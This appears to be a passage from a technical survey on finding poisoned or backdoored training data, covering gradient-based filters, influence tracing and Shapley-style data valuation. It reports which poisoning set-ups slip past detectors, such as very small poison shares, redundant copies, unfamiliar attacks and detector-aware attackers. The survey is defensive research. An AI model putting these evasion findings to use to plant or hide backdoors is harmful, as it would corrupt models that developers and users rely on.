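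Judges can also use a lot of computation and flag too many benign examples. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, by asking it to look for logical inconsistencies in training examples. It flagged 43% of benign examples, compared with 64% of examples in one poisoned set. Each example took about 45 seconds, so checking 100 million documents one after another would take over 140 years. Running many judges in parallel would save time but not computation, and a 43% false-positive rate would still make the results useless.

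### Detectors that found almost everything

Some recent detectors have done far better. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, examine each example's gradient, which describes how the model's parameters would have to change to predict that example better. For the model's final layer, the gradient is a large grid of numbers. A standard calculation breaks it down into separate directions of change, each with a strength. The detector takes the 16 strongest, converts their strengths into shares p₁ to p₁₆ that add up to 1, and measures how evenly they are spread:

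H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

H is 0 if one direction has all the strength and 1 if all 16 have equal strength. Poisoned examples tend to have a higher H. The researchers attribute this to a poisoned example having to preserve the model's normal behaviour while teaching it the trigger, which spreads the change over more directions.

They tested four backdoors on each of four question-answering datasets, with 10% of the examples poisoned. Recall was 100% in all 16 cases, and none of the models trained on the filtered data responded to the trigger. F1 was above 0.97 on three of the datasets. On the fourth it was between 0.69 and 0.74, because over 40% of the flagged examples were clean. Recall stayed at 100% as the team varied the share of poison from 1% to 90%, while two older detectors based on clustering did badly at the lowest and highest shares. An attack the team designed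 to evade the new detector failed.

The detector wrongly removed 2.8% of examples on average from data with no poison, and 10.6% in the worst case. It scores each example separately, so its running time grows in proportion to the dataset's size. At 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, 100 million examples would take one processor about three to eight weeks.

These experiments used no more than 5,000 training examples at a time, and all the backdoors taught the same fixed response, so they provide little evidence about faint preferences like the one in the previous experiments. *ProtegoFed* (2026), from an overlapping team, reports perfect or near-perfect recall in federated fine-tuning, where an older clustering detector missed most or all of the poison.

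*TraceGuard* covers a wider range of attacks. The filter screens pictures and their captions before training, using measures such as how often a phrase recurs and whether similar pictures have similar captions. The idea is that a small amount of poison must repeatedly push the model towards the same behaviour, which leaves a pattern that an attacker can't remove without weakening the attack. Across 19 attacks, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. The best of the other filters removed 46.9% of the poison and 23% of the clean data. After filtering, 13 of the 19 attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time.

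High recall did not always stop an attack. The filter caught 91% of the poison in one attack that still succeeded 94% of the time. In a further test on that attack, removing only the detected poison left a success rate of 79%, while removing all of it cut the rate to under 2%.

When the researchers reduced one attack's share of the data to below 5%, the filter missed the poison at all four levels they tried. They also tested attackers who knew how the filter worked. One cut the filter's recall to 13% and succeeded 16% of the time, up from under 2%. Another cut recall to 1% but weakened the attack so much that it worked only 8% of the time even without a filter, which partly supports the idea behind the method.

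The attacks that detectors caught usually linked a trigger or concept to a fixed result, and they made up at least 1% of the data. Draganov and colleagues also caught attacks of that kind with simple checks. The detectors struggled when the poisoned examples were few or looked like ordinary answers. Developers have good reason to run these filters, but the filters will probably work best against attacks that resemble the ones in the experiments.

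### From planted poison to unknown poison

If a detector catches all 500 planted examples of one kind, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses less than about 0.6% of similar examples. This calculation does not cover new kinds of attack, because the attacks researchers test are not a random sample of the attacks used in practice. If a detector catches 99% of the poison from familiar attacks and 5% from unfamiliar ones, its overall recall would be about 90% when a tenth of real poison is unfamiliar and 52% when half is. Nobody knows the true proportion, and attackers have a reason to switch to unfamiliar attacks if detectors reliably catch the familiar ones.

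Most experiments also plant far more poison than an attacker might need. Zhao and colleagues tested no share below 1%, which is 4,000 times the share of 250 documents among 100 million. A developer can test a filter more realistically by planting harmless examples, such as a nonsense trigger paired with a harmless reply, in a copy of the real dataset at the share expected from an attacker. A filter that misses them is inadequate for at least that kind of poison, but one that finds them all may still miss other kinds, as the proofs against universal detection imply.

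The false-positive rate is much easier to measure on real data. When poison is very rare, almost everything a filter flags is clean, so the share of the dataset it flags is a good estimate of its false-positive rate. The developer can calculate this without knowing which examples are poisoned, or whether any are.

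## Planted-poison experiments: tracing a model's behaviour back to training examples

A filter relies on a guess about what poison looks like. Once a model has produced a bad output, a developer has better evidence, because that output reflects what the model learned from the poison. Tracing methods use the output to score every training example. Researchers test these methods by planting poisoned examples and checking whether those examples get the highest scores.

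### The effect of removing one example

Many tracing methods estimate the leave-one-out effect because measuring it takes a separate training run for each of the N examples. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) showed how to estimate all N effects from the trained model, using a technique statisticians had developed for much smaller models.

The estimate combines gradients with curvature. An example's gradient, written ∇L, lists how quickly the model's loss on that example would rise as each parameter increased. The Hessian, H, is a table of numbers describing how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained model. Removing one example hardly moves the parameters where the loss curves sharply, because the other examples hold them in place, but it can move them a lot where the loss is nearly flat.

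Let z be a training example and t the output that the developer wants to explain. Removing z changes the loss on t by approximately

(1/N) × ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Read from right to left, the formula divides the gradient of z by the curvature to get the movement of the parameters, then uses the gradient of t to convert that movement into a change in loss. The factor 1/N appears because each example carries 1/N of the total weight. A positive result means the model would be less likely to produce t without z, so z helped cause t.

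This is easy to check by hand with a model that learns only an average. The average of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 12 is 4. With squared error as the loss, the gradient for the value 12 is 2 × (4 − 12) = −16, and the curvature is 2. The estimated change in the average from removing 12 is (1/5) × (−16/2) = −1.6. The average of the other four values is 2, so the true change is −2.

The estimate is too small because the formula treats removal as a tiny change in weight, but here removal takes away a fifth of the data. For an average, the estimate is always (N − 1)/N of the true change, so with 1,000 values it would be off by only 0.1%. Converting the change in the average into a change in loss adds another error. If t is a new value of 2, its loss falls from 4 to 0 when the 12 is removed. The formula predicts a fall of 6.4, which is impossible because squared error can't be negative.

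Koh and Liang compared the estimates with actual retraining. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, trained on 55,000 pictures, the predicted and actual changes matched closely. For a small neural network, the correlation between them was 0.86 across the 100 most influential pictures. The formula assumes that training has reached the minimum of the loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Neither was true of the network, so they had to add a constant to the curvature. The network also had only 2,616 parameters, about a three-millionth as many as an 8-billion-parameter language model.

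In another test, the researchers took hospital records for about 20,000 diabetic patients and deleted 20 of the 24 children, leaving three who had returned to hospital and one who had not. The model then wrongly predicted that many other children would return. Tracing one of these errors gave the four remaining children scores 30 to 40 times as large as any other patient's. Looking at the model's parameters would not have exposed the problem, because 14 of the 127 patient characteristics had more weight than being a child.

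### Making the calculation affordable

Computing and inverting the Hessian for a model with p parameters and N training examples takes roughly Np² + p³ operations. The digit classifier had 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian had about 61 million entries. The Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters would have 6.4 × 10^19. Koh and Liang avoid building the Hessian. They need only the product of its inverse and one gradient, which they approximate by repeated steps that each take about as long as computing a gradient. The developer does this once for each bad output, then compares the result with every training example's gradient.

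A method called EK-FAC simplifies the curvature itself. It treats each layer of the network separately and replaces the layer's large table with two small ones, then corrects the strength of the curvature in each direction. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full table has a trillion entries, while the two small ones have two million in total. Li (2025) recounts in *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* that Anthropic used EK-FAC in 2023 on models with up to 52 billion parameters. To reduce computation further, its researchers first narrowed the training data to examples that shared words with the output. That shortcut could miss poisoned examples worded differently from the output they cause.

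TracIn leaves out curvature and follows the training process instead. When a model trains on z, its parameters move in the direction that lowers the loss on z. If the gradients of z and t point the same way, that step also lowers the loss on t. TracIn adds up these effects over checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

score = sum over checkpoints of η × (∇L(z) · ∇L(t))

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and the dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the results. LESS, a version for language models, compares only the directions of the gradients.

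TRAK shrinks each gradient to a much shorter list of numbers, each a random combination of the original entries. With 8,192 numbers per gradient, this typically changes the similarity between two gradients' directions, on a scale from −1 to 1, by only about 0.01. TRAK then corrects the short lists for curvature and averages the scores over several models.

*f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) compares how the methods' computation scales. In the table, T is the number of checkpoints, M is the number of models TRAK averages over, and s is the length of the shortened gradients.

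| Method | Growth in work | If the model has twice as many parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions with the full Hessian | Np² + p³ | Four to eight times the work |
| TracIn and LESS | T × N × p | Twice the work |
| TRAK, after computing the gradients | M × (Ns² + s³) | No change |

Every method still needs a gradient for each training example, which takes about as much computation as training on that example once. Scoring all of Olmo 3's six trillion pretraining tokens at a single checkpoint would therefore take roughly as much computation as the pretraining itself. That is far less computation than retraining without each document in turn, but it could double the developer's bill. If the developer stores the shortened gradients, it can reuse them to trace later bad outputs. The shortened gradients for 9.7 billion web pages, at 8,192 numbers each, would fill about 160 terabytes.

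### Why each poisoned example can look harmless

A perfect estimate of the leave-one-out effect might still fail to find the poison. In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) planted a backdoor using 20 of about 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and calculated every picture's influence on the model's mistakes when the trigger was present. Only 2 of the 20 poisoned pictures were among the 190 with the highest scores. That is much better than the average of less than 0.1 expected by chance, but inspecting all 190 would give a recall of 10% and a precision of 1%.

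To check whether the approximation was causing the problem, the team measured some effects exactly. They trained 39 models, each leaving out a different picture: the ten with the highest scores, the ten with the lowest, and the remaining poisoned pictures. Many of the poisoned pictures had effects nearly as small as those of clean ones. Lin and colleagues concluded that a more precise estimate would not solve the problem.

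The poisoned examples are redundant, so removing any one of them leaves the backdoor in place. When the same team planted 50 poisoned pictures, deleting a random half of the entire dataset did not reduce the model's confidence in the attacker's label.

A made-up formula shows how large the gap can be. Suppose that m poisoned examples make the model give the attacker's answer with probability 1 − 0.8^m. With 20 examples, the probability is 98.8%. Removing one lowers it by 0.3 percentage points, which would be very hard to tell apart from the variation between training runs. The 20 separate effects add up to less than 6 points, but removing all 20 examples together lowers the probability by 98.8 points. With 50 poisoned examples, removing one would lower the probability by only about 0.0004 points, so planting more poison makes each example appear less responsible for the model's behaviour.

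Koh and Liang had already left open the question of how a whole group of training examples, such as all the patients from one hospital, affects a model, because their formula only works if the model doesn't change much. Lin and colleagues instead propose retraining the model on random subsets of the data that are small enough that most of the poison is often missing.

### Comparing directions instead of sizes

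Poison can also get a low score because the model has learned it so well. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* that an example with a very low loss also has a very small gradient. In a standard two-class classifier, the size of the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the example's label. If p is 99.99% for a poisoned picture and 90% for a clean one, this alone makes the poisoned picture's score a thousand times smaller.

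The researchers demonstrated this with a task that should have been easy. They trained models to distinguish frogs from aeroplanes using 10,000 pictures, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane". These models always classified new zeros as aeroplanes, while models trained without the zeros classified them almost at random, so the 150 zeros had to be responsible. Yet none of the four tracing methods, which included influence functions and TracIn, consistently ranked zeros among the five most influential pictures, and influence functions ranked frogs highest.

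Their remedy, renormalisation, is to divide every gradient by its length, leaving only its direction. They measured the improvement using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the average precision as a developer works down the ranking until they have found every bad example. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of examples that are bad, here 0.015. Renormalisation raised the AUPRC by a factor of up to 25.

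The team then tried four published attacks on speech, images and text. Their renormalised version of TracIn ranked the poison almost perfectly in the speech and text attacks, and identified most of it in the two image attacks. A random search would have been least likely to find the poison in the text attack, where 50 of about 67,000 examples were poisoned. In every test, the team gave the method one of the attacker's actual targets to start from.

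After renormalisation, scores measure whether training on an example pushes the model in the same direction as the bad output, instead of estimating what would happen if the example were missing. A hundred near-copies of the same poison can therefore all score highly, even if removing any one of them would make no difference. But a harmless example can also score highly if it happens to push the model in a similar direction.

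### Changing the output and tracing it again

Another way to separate poison from merely similar examples is to change the data and see how the scores respond. In *Delta-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) start from one image that shows the effects of poisoning. They apply transformations meant to break its connection with the poisoned training examples while leaving clean ones largely unaffected. They then look for examples whose influence falls sharply. In tests with three attacks and three image datasets, removing the examples this method found undid the poisoning better than removing those found by any of five other detectors. They also report that EK-FAC and TRAK, used on their own, often failed to find the poison.

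For text, Li reverses the meaning of the test questions, for example by adding "Not:" at the start. A normal training example that supported a positive answer should now count against that answer. A poisoned example has taught the model to respond to a trigger whatever the rest of the sentence means, so its influence should stay the same. One version of the detector compares influence across six such changes, and another flags an example only if it looks suspicious under several kinds of change.

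The test used a small language model and 1,000 short texts labelled by sentiment, 33 of them poisoned. The comparison across changes caught all 33 with a precision of 66%, so it flagged about 50 examples. The voting version caught 91% of them with no false positives. An earlier version with only one change had flagged 653 examples in a different dataset, but only 23 were poisoned, a precision of 3.5%. That version also started from the 100 test questions with the most trigger words. A defender who didn't know the trigger couldn't choose those questions, although Li describes the approach as needing no prior knowledge of the attack.

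Results on other tasks were weaker. In a set of school maths problems with 1% of the examples poisoned, six of the ten highest-ranked examples were poisoned, but only 15 of the top 100 were. After Li removed those 100 and retrained, the model stopped giving the attacker's reply. The training set has about 7,500 problems, so about 60 poisoned ones must have remained. They may have been too few to create the backdoor, but a single retrained model is weak evidence for that.

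The full method needed too much memory on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. A simpler cut-off caught all the poison, but with a precision of only 5.9%. Since 5% of the data was poisoned, it must have flagged about 85% of the data, barely better than flagging everything. Computing time is also a problem for larger datasets. Scoring 1,000 examples with six changes took up to four hours on one processor, even with EK-FAC. At that rate, 100 million examples would take about 46 years.

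### Scores that change between training runs

Tracing scores can differ a lot between two training runs on the same data. Panda and colleagues trained a digit classifier twice, changing only the order of two pictures. One of those pictures got a high influence score in the first run and a much lower one in the second. Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK were all unstable in this way, so an example that a developer deletes as harmful after one run might look unimportant after the next.

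The f-INE method treats influence as a statistical test. At each checkpoint, it measures how similar the bad output's gradient is to the gradients of two random batches, one with the suspected example and one without. This gives two sets of measurements, and the score reflects how easy it is to tell which set a measurement came from. If both sets follow bell curves with the same spread, the score is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. TracIn and LESS use only averages, so they can miss an example that matters a lot at a few checkpoints and very little at the rest.

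The researchers tested f-INE on Llama 3.1 8B, using a fine-tuning dataset of about 1,000 examples. They added 50 instructions with answers that were subtly hostile to Joe Biden and 50 with answers that were negative about abortion. Given ten test questions about Biden, f-INE ranked more than 60% of the Biden poison in the top fifth, compared with 44% for LESS and an expected 20% for random choice. The average relative variation in its scores between runs was also 64% lower than for LESS.

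Still, only about one in seven examples in that top fifth was Biden poison, and more than a third of the poison fell outside it. f-INE also wasn't better at everything. When the team mislabelled 20% of a set of handwritten digits, f-INE found almost exactly as many of the errors as TracIn did.

### Tracing compared with simpler methods

Tracing takes more computation than running a ready-made classifier on each example, so it is only worthwhile if it finds examples the classifier misses. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with conversations that teach a model to comply with harmful requests. One experiment hid 97 unsafe conversations among about 41,700 others, 127 of which showed the assistant responding safely to an unsafe request.

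Tracing from the model's own harmful answers didn't work well, because most words in a long answer are ordinary and obscure the effect of the harmful ones. The researchers instead used a safety classifier to pick out fewer than 200 suspicious training examples, checked them by hand, and traced from those that were unsafe. Of the 100 highest-ranked conversations, 51 were unsafe, compared with 46 for Wildguard, a classifier trained to recognise harmful content. In a second experiment, which used unsafe examples from a collection called XSTest, Wildguard did slightly better, with 59 against 57.

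The team then deleted the top 100 examples from each ranking and retrained. The table shows how many test requests Llama 3 8B answered harmfully.

| Training data | ToxicChat, out of 30 | XSTest, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| All data, including the unsafe examples | 28 | 10 |
| After deleting Wildguard's top 100 | 27 | 3 |
| After deleting tracing's top 100 | 26 | 1 |
| Ordinary conversations only | 20 | 0 |

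Tracing did better, but by only one or two answers in each column. The difference was larger for a second model, Gemma 2 9B, which gave 20 harmful answers out of 30 on ToxicChat after tracing and 24 after Wildguard. Since the tracing method depended on a safety classifier and human checks, it is better seen as a second stage than as a replacement.

A classifier for harmful content is of little use against harm it was not trained to recognise. Pan and colleagues also hid 150 biographies with gender-biased job labels among 10,000 normal ones, then traced 50 biased predictions back to the training data. The top 100 examples included 61 of the biased biographies with Llama and 67 with Gemma, while a search by text similarity found 50. Deleting the top 100 and retraining reduced the gap between how often the model recognised male and female physicians from 8 to 2 percentage points for Gemma, but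 only from 16 to 14 for Llama, evidently because finding 61 of the 150 was not enough.

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared more tracing methods under the same conditions in their benchmark, *DATE-LM*. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations, then made the task harder by adding examples in which the assistant safely refuses a harmful request. The table gives the AUPRC, averaged over three sources of unsafe examples.

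| Method | Ordinary conversations | With safe refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| Wildguard | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3, another safety classifier | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Similar internal representations, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Similar gradient directions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| LESS, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| EK-FAC, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.61 | 0.33 |

The third method uses no gradients. It looks for training examples that the model represents similarly to known unsafe ones, and it beat every tracing method in this table. Adding refusals hurt all the methods that rely on similarity, because a refusal to explain how to make a weapon closely resembles an explanation. A developer who trusted the tracing scores would delete many of the examples that make the model safer. The team left EK-FAC out of the tests on the larger model because it did not scale, although Anthropic had used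 it on much larger models, presumably with more computing power.

Tracing did better when matching words was less useful. Another task was to find the training examples behind a false fact, after the researchers had replaced names so that keyword search wouldn't find them. With the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, LESS put 50% of the relevant examples in its top 50, while comparing representations reached 38% and keyword search 31%. With Llama 3.1 8B, comparing gradient directions and comparing representations both reached about 63%.

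Jiao and colleagues also tested how well the methods choose useful pretraining documents. They selected text for a short final stage of training a 1-billion-parameter model and averaged its scores on seven standard tests. Random selection gave 49.8%. Comparing gradients and searching for keywords both gave 50.3%, but the gradient method used 11 times as much computation. A small classifier that rates how educational a page is gave 50.6% with 7% more computation than random selection. Comparing gradients therefore added little here, and the experiment didn't test whether it could find a few hundred poisoned documents in a pretraining dataset.

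### When nobody has seen a bad output

Most of these methods need a known bad output or known bad examples. A developer who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger has neither. One alternative is to measure each training example's influence on itself, which tends to be high for mislabelled examples because nothing else in the data supports their labels. Koh and Liang tested this by reversing the labels of 10% of about 4,100 emails in a spam dataset. Checking emails in order of self-influence found the reversed labels faster than checking those with the highest loss first. But backdoored examples support one another, so this score is much less likely to expose them.

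Hammoudeh and Lowd instead search for the attacker's targets among a large set of test inputs:

1. For each test input, calculate the renormalised influence of every training example.
2. Subtract the median score and divide by a measure of spread that a few extreme values can't distort.
3. Note how large the tenth-highest score is, or some other fixed rank.
4. Investigate the test inputs for which that score is unusually high.

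The scores for a normal input roughly follow a bell curve, but for a target, the poisoned examples form a separate group at the top. Using the tenth-highest score instead of the highest prevents one odd training example from causing an alarm, but it makes an attack with fewer than ten poisoned examples hard to detect. After finding a target, the developer deletes the training examples with extreme scores and retrains, repeating this until the model's answer to that input changes, so there is no need to guess in advance how much data to delete.

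The search can succeed only if the test inputs include a target, which for a backdoor means an input containing the trigger. If one in a million user requests contains the trigger, the developer needs about three million random requests for a 95% chance of including one that does. The developer can reuse the training examples' gradients for each request, but still has to compare every request with every training example. For three million requests and 100 million examples, that is 300 trillion comparisons at each checkpoint.

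## Valuation experiments: scoring data by what it adds to a model

Data valuation scores training data by how much it adds to the model's performance on validation data, a set of trusted examples kept out of training. Most developers already measure this performance, whereas tracing needs a bad output or a set of test inputs that includes one. Bad data should get a low or negative value, so the developer can check the lowest-valued items first.

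### Dividing the credit among three sources

Suppose a developer has three sources. A and B are duplicates with correct labels, and C is mislabelled. The developer trains a separate model on each combination of sources and measures each model's accuracy.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 0.50 |
| A, B, or both | 0.80 |
| C | 0.40 |
| A and C, or B and C | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.75 |

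To calculate Shapley values, the developer adds the three sources one at a time, records how much each one changes the model's accuracy, and averages each source's changes over all six possible orders.

| Order of arrival | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +0.30 | 0 | −0.05 |
| A, C, B | +0.30 | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| B, A, C | 0 | +0.30 | −0.05 |
| B, C, A | +0.05 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
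| C, A, B | +0.30 | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| C, B, A | +0.05 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| **Shapley value (average)** | +0.167 | +0.167 | −0.083 |
| **Leave-one-out effect** | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

If v(S) is the performance of a model trained on the set S, the value of item i among N items is

φᵢ = (1/N) × sum over all sets S without i of [v(S with i) − v(S)] / (N−1 choose |S|)

where |S| is the number of items in S. Lloyd Shapley introduced this formula in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a group of players. It is the only one that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

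- Efficiency: the values add up to the total gain, here 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25.
- Symmetry: two items that make the same difference to every set get the same value.
- Null player: an item that never makes a difference gets zero.
- Linearity: if the performance measure is the sum of two others, so is each item's value.

Both measures correctly single out C, but they score the duplicates differently. Removing either A or B alone lowers accuracy by only 0.05 because the other is still there. Someone who judged them by their leave-one-out effects might delete both, and accuracy would fall from 0.75 to 0.40. The Shapley value also counts the orders in which A is added before B, so it divides their joint contribution to accuracy between them.

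That sharing lets contributors who open several accounts raise their total value by submitting duplicates. Without C, A and B are worth 0.15 each. If the owner of A submits a second copy under another name, each of the three copies is worth 0.10, so that owner's total rises to 0.20 and B's falls to 0.10, even though B's data is as good as before.

### What the values cost to compute

Scoring N sources exactly takes 2^N training runs, one for each combination of sources. That is eight runs for three sources, about a million for 20, and about 3 × 10^144 for the 480 web bins of Olmo 3.

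Permutation sampling uses randomly drawn orders instead of all of them. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, give a number of orders that is sufficient:

(2r²N/ε²) × ln(2N/δ)

Here r is the range of the performance measure, which is 1 for accuracy, and δ is the accepted probability of failure. The permitted error, ε, is measured as the square root of the sum of the squared errors in all N values. Each order takes N training runs, so the total number of runs grows as N² log N. The formula assumes only that performance has a fixed range. If the model can also learn from new data without retraining from scratch, each order takes one pass through the data, and the number of training runs grows as N log N.

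The guarantee requires about 17 million runs for 100 sources with ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05. Developers who don't need the guarantee use far fewer. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) values whole sources with 64 random orders and small stand-in models, which would take at most 6,400 runs for 100 sources. In the three-source example, 64 orders would estimate A's value to within about 0.03.

Jia and colleagues reduce the number of runs needed for the guarantee with an estimator based on group testing. It trains each model on a random pool of sources and uses the result for every source. It compares two sources using the pools that contain one but not the other. It chooses a pool size of k with probability proportional to 1/k + 1/(N − k), which makes very small and very large pools more likely, so that these comparisons average out to the difference between the two Shapley values. It then finds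 a set of values that fits all the differences and adds up to the total. The number of runs grows as N(log N)², again assuming only a fixed range. Going from 1,000 sources to 10,000 multiplies the runs by about 18, compared with 133 for permutation sampling.

This is still much faster growth than in ordinary group testing, where about 110 tests could find 5 bad sources among 5,000. Ordinary group testing only identifies the bad items, while this estimator must produce an accurate value for every item, good or bad. Jia and colleagues also describe a method that needs less computation when a few items hold most of the value, but it assumes that adding data never lowers performance, which rules out the harmful data a detector is looking for.

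Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, save time by stopping partway through each order. Once a model trained on the first examples in an order performs about as well as one trained on all the data, they count the remaining examples' contributions as zero. Their estimates had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true values on artificial datasets of 4 to 14 examples, which were small enough for the true values to be calculated exactly.

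### Cheaper values and what they give up

Nearest-neighbour Shapley replaces the developer's model with one that labels a new example by looking at the most similar training examples. Suppose the model copies the label of the single nearest example, and scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or no data. Three training examples, from nearest to farthest, have a correct, a wrong and a correct label. The example with the wrong label lowers the score only if it is added after the farthest and before the nearest. This happens in one of the six possible orders, so its value is −1/6. The nearest example has a value of 5/6 and the farthest 1/3. A formula gives such values from the ranking of distances, with no training runs. But the values describe the nearest-neighbour model, and the developer's own model may use the data differently.

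Beta Shapley gives small sets more weight than the ordinary Shapley value, which gives every size of set the same total weight. It does this because one more example hardly changes a model that already has plenty of data. Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, tested this on datasets of 200 examples, a tenth of them mislabelled. Adding a mislabelled example to a small set had a clearly different effect from adding a clean one, but beyond about 150 examples the two effects were hard to tell apart. With the new weights, the values no longer add up to the total gain, which doesn't matter if the developer only needs a ranking.

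Data Banzhaf (Wang and Jia, 2022) gives every individual set equal weight. In the three-source example, the values are 0.1625 for A and B and −0.0875 for C, which add up to 0.2375 instead of 0.25. In return, the values are simple to estimate. The developer trains models on random subsets that include each item with probability one half, then subtracts the average performance of the models trained without an item from the average of those trained with it. Every run counts towards every item's value, so the number of runs needed to estimate each value to within a fixed error grows only as log N.

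Logarithmic growth in the number of runs assumes a fixed error, which is unrealistic for single examples. A typical example among a million contributes about a millionth of the total gain, so the permitted error has to shrink as the dataset grows, and the number of runs rises with the inverse square of that error. Logarithmic growth is realistic only for items whose effect stays large, such as a bad source that lowers accuracy by several points.

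*LAVA* (Just, Kang and colleagues, 2023) calculates how far the training data would have to move to match the validation data. This "optimal transport" distance is like the least work needed to reshape one pile of earth into another. The distance between two examples depends on how much their contents differ and on how much examples with one's label typically differ from examples with the other's. An example gets a low value if giving it more weight would push the training data further from the validation data. Once the distance is known, finding these values takes almost no extra computation, and a fast approximate method can compute the distance in time that grows nearly in proportion to the amount of data. LAVA doesn't directly measure what an example does to a model's performance, and it relies on the validation data being clean and representative. It also needs a good way to represent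 the examples, which in the image tests came from a network trained on 10,000 validation pictures.

In-run Data Shapley gets its values from a single training run. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, divide the credit for each small training step instead of for the finished model. Over one step, the effects of the examples in a batch roughly add up, so the credit for example z is

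η × (∇L(validation) · ∇L(z))

where η is the learning rate and ∇L is a gradient, as in the tracing formulas. Summed over every step, this is the same as an ideal version of the TracIn score. A more exact version includes interactions between examples and divides the credit among near-copies. The simple version adds almost nothing to training time because it reuses calculations that training already performs, while the more exact one makes training about twice as slow. The result describes one particular run and doesn't predict what would happen if the developer retrained without z. The developer also has to choose the validation data before training, or save checkpoints and approximate the values later.

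### Finding wrong labels

Ghorbani and Zou deliberately mislabeled 600 of 3,000 emails, 100 of 1,000 flower pictures and 100 of 1,000 clothing pictures. Checking examples in order of Shapley value, lowest first, found the errors with the fewest inspections in all three datasets. Ranking by leave-one-out effect worked reasonably well on the flowers but was about as good as random inspection on the other two.

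In another test, the training data was 1,155 pictures of skin lesions from a web image search, and the validation data came from experts. Removing pictures with negative values and giving more weight to the most valuable ones raised accuracy from 29.6% to 37.8%. The values can therefore help clean up data like this, although accuracy was still low.

Wang and Jia flipped the labels of 10% of the examples in 13 datasets, then flagged the 10% with the lowest values under each method. Because the number flagged equals the number of errors, precision and recall are the same, and random flagging would find 10% of them. On CIFAR-10 images, Data Banzhaf did best, finding 22% of the errors, compared with 15% for Data Shapley and 9% for leave-one-out. On a fraud dataset, Shapley found 65% and Banzhaf 47%. Banzhaf had the best average on six datasets, Shapley on three, versions of Beta Shapley on three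 and leave-one-out on one.

*OpenDataVal* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compared eleven methods on training sets of 1,000 examples, with 5% to 20% of the examples corrupted. Data-OOB was clearly the best at finding wrong labels. It trains many models on random samples of the data and checks whether the models not trained on a given example predict its label. On a physics dataset with 20% wrong labels, it had an F1 score of 0.65, compared with 0.53 for nearest-neighbour Shapley and 0.29 for random values. Data Shapley and Beta Shapley were also better than random on most datasets.

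In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, Data Banzhaf, LAVA, leave-one-out effects, influence functions and the average marginal effect (a relative of the Shapley value) were all close to random at finding wrong labels. This contradicts the papers that introduced Data Banzhaf and LAVA, though different test conditions may partly explain the disagreement. Jiang and colleagues used logistic regression and mostly tables of numbers, whereas Wang and Jia tested Data Banzhaf with neural networks and Just and colleagues tested LAVA on images.

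When the corruption was random noise in the examples themselves, LAVA was usually the best. *LossVal* (2024), which introduces a rival method, also finds that LAVA does best on noisy inputs and that no method is best in every case. A method that finds bad data may still be poor at finding good data. When Jiang and colleagues removed the examples that Data-OOB rated most valuable, accuracy often fell less than when they removed examples at random.

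The methods varied in speed as much as in accuracy. LAVA and nearest-neighbour Shapley were the fastest on most datasets, and Data Shapley and Beta Shapley were among the slowest because they need many training runs.

### Backdoors that leave accuracy unchanged

Values based on validation accuracy can miss backdoors, because attackers design them to leave accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged. If a poisoned example doesn't change validation accuracy, whatever other data the model trains on, its Shapley value is zero by the null-player axiom, the same as for a harmless example that has no effect. A poisoned example that also improves validation accuracy, like the correctly labelled cats in hats, can have a positive value. More computing power doesn't help, because these are the correct values for the chosen measure.

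One solution is to score how often the model gives the attacker's answer when the trigger is present instead. The poisoned examples should then have the highest values. The previous section used a made-up formula in which m poisoned examples produce the attacker's answer with probability 1 − 0.8^m. If clean examples have no effect on that probability, each poisoned example has the following value, in percentage points.

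| Poisoned examples | Leave-one-out effect | Banzhaf value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| 50 | 0.0004 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

The Shapley value works best on redundant poison because it gives a lot of weight to small sets, where poisoned examples are scarce and each one matters. The Banzhaf value mostly reflects sets with about half the data. If there are 50 poisoned examples, such a set contains about 25, so adding one more changes little. Beta Shapley gives small sets extra weight, which can make it less effective when a backdoor needs at least 100 documents to work, because very small sets contain too few of them for any one to make a difference.

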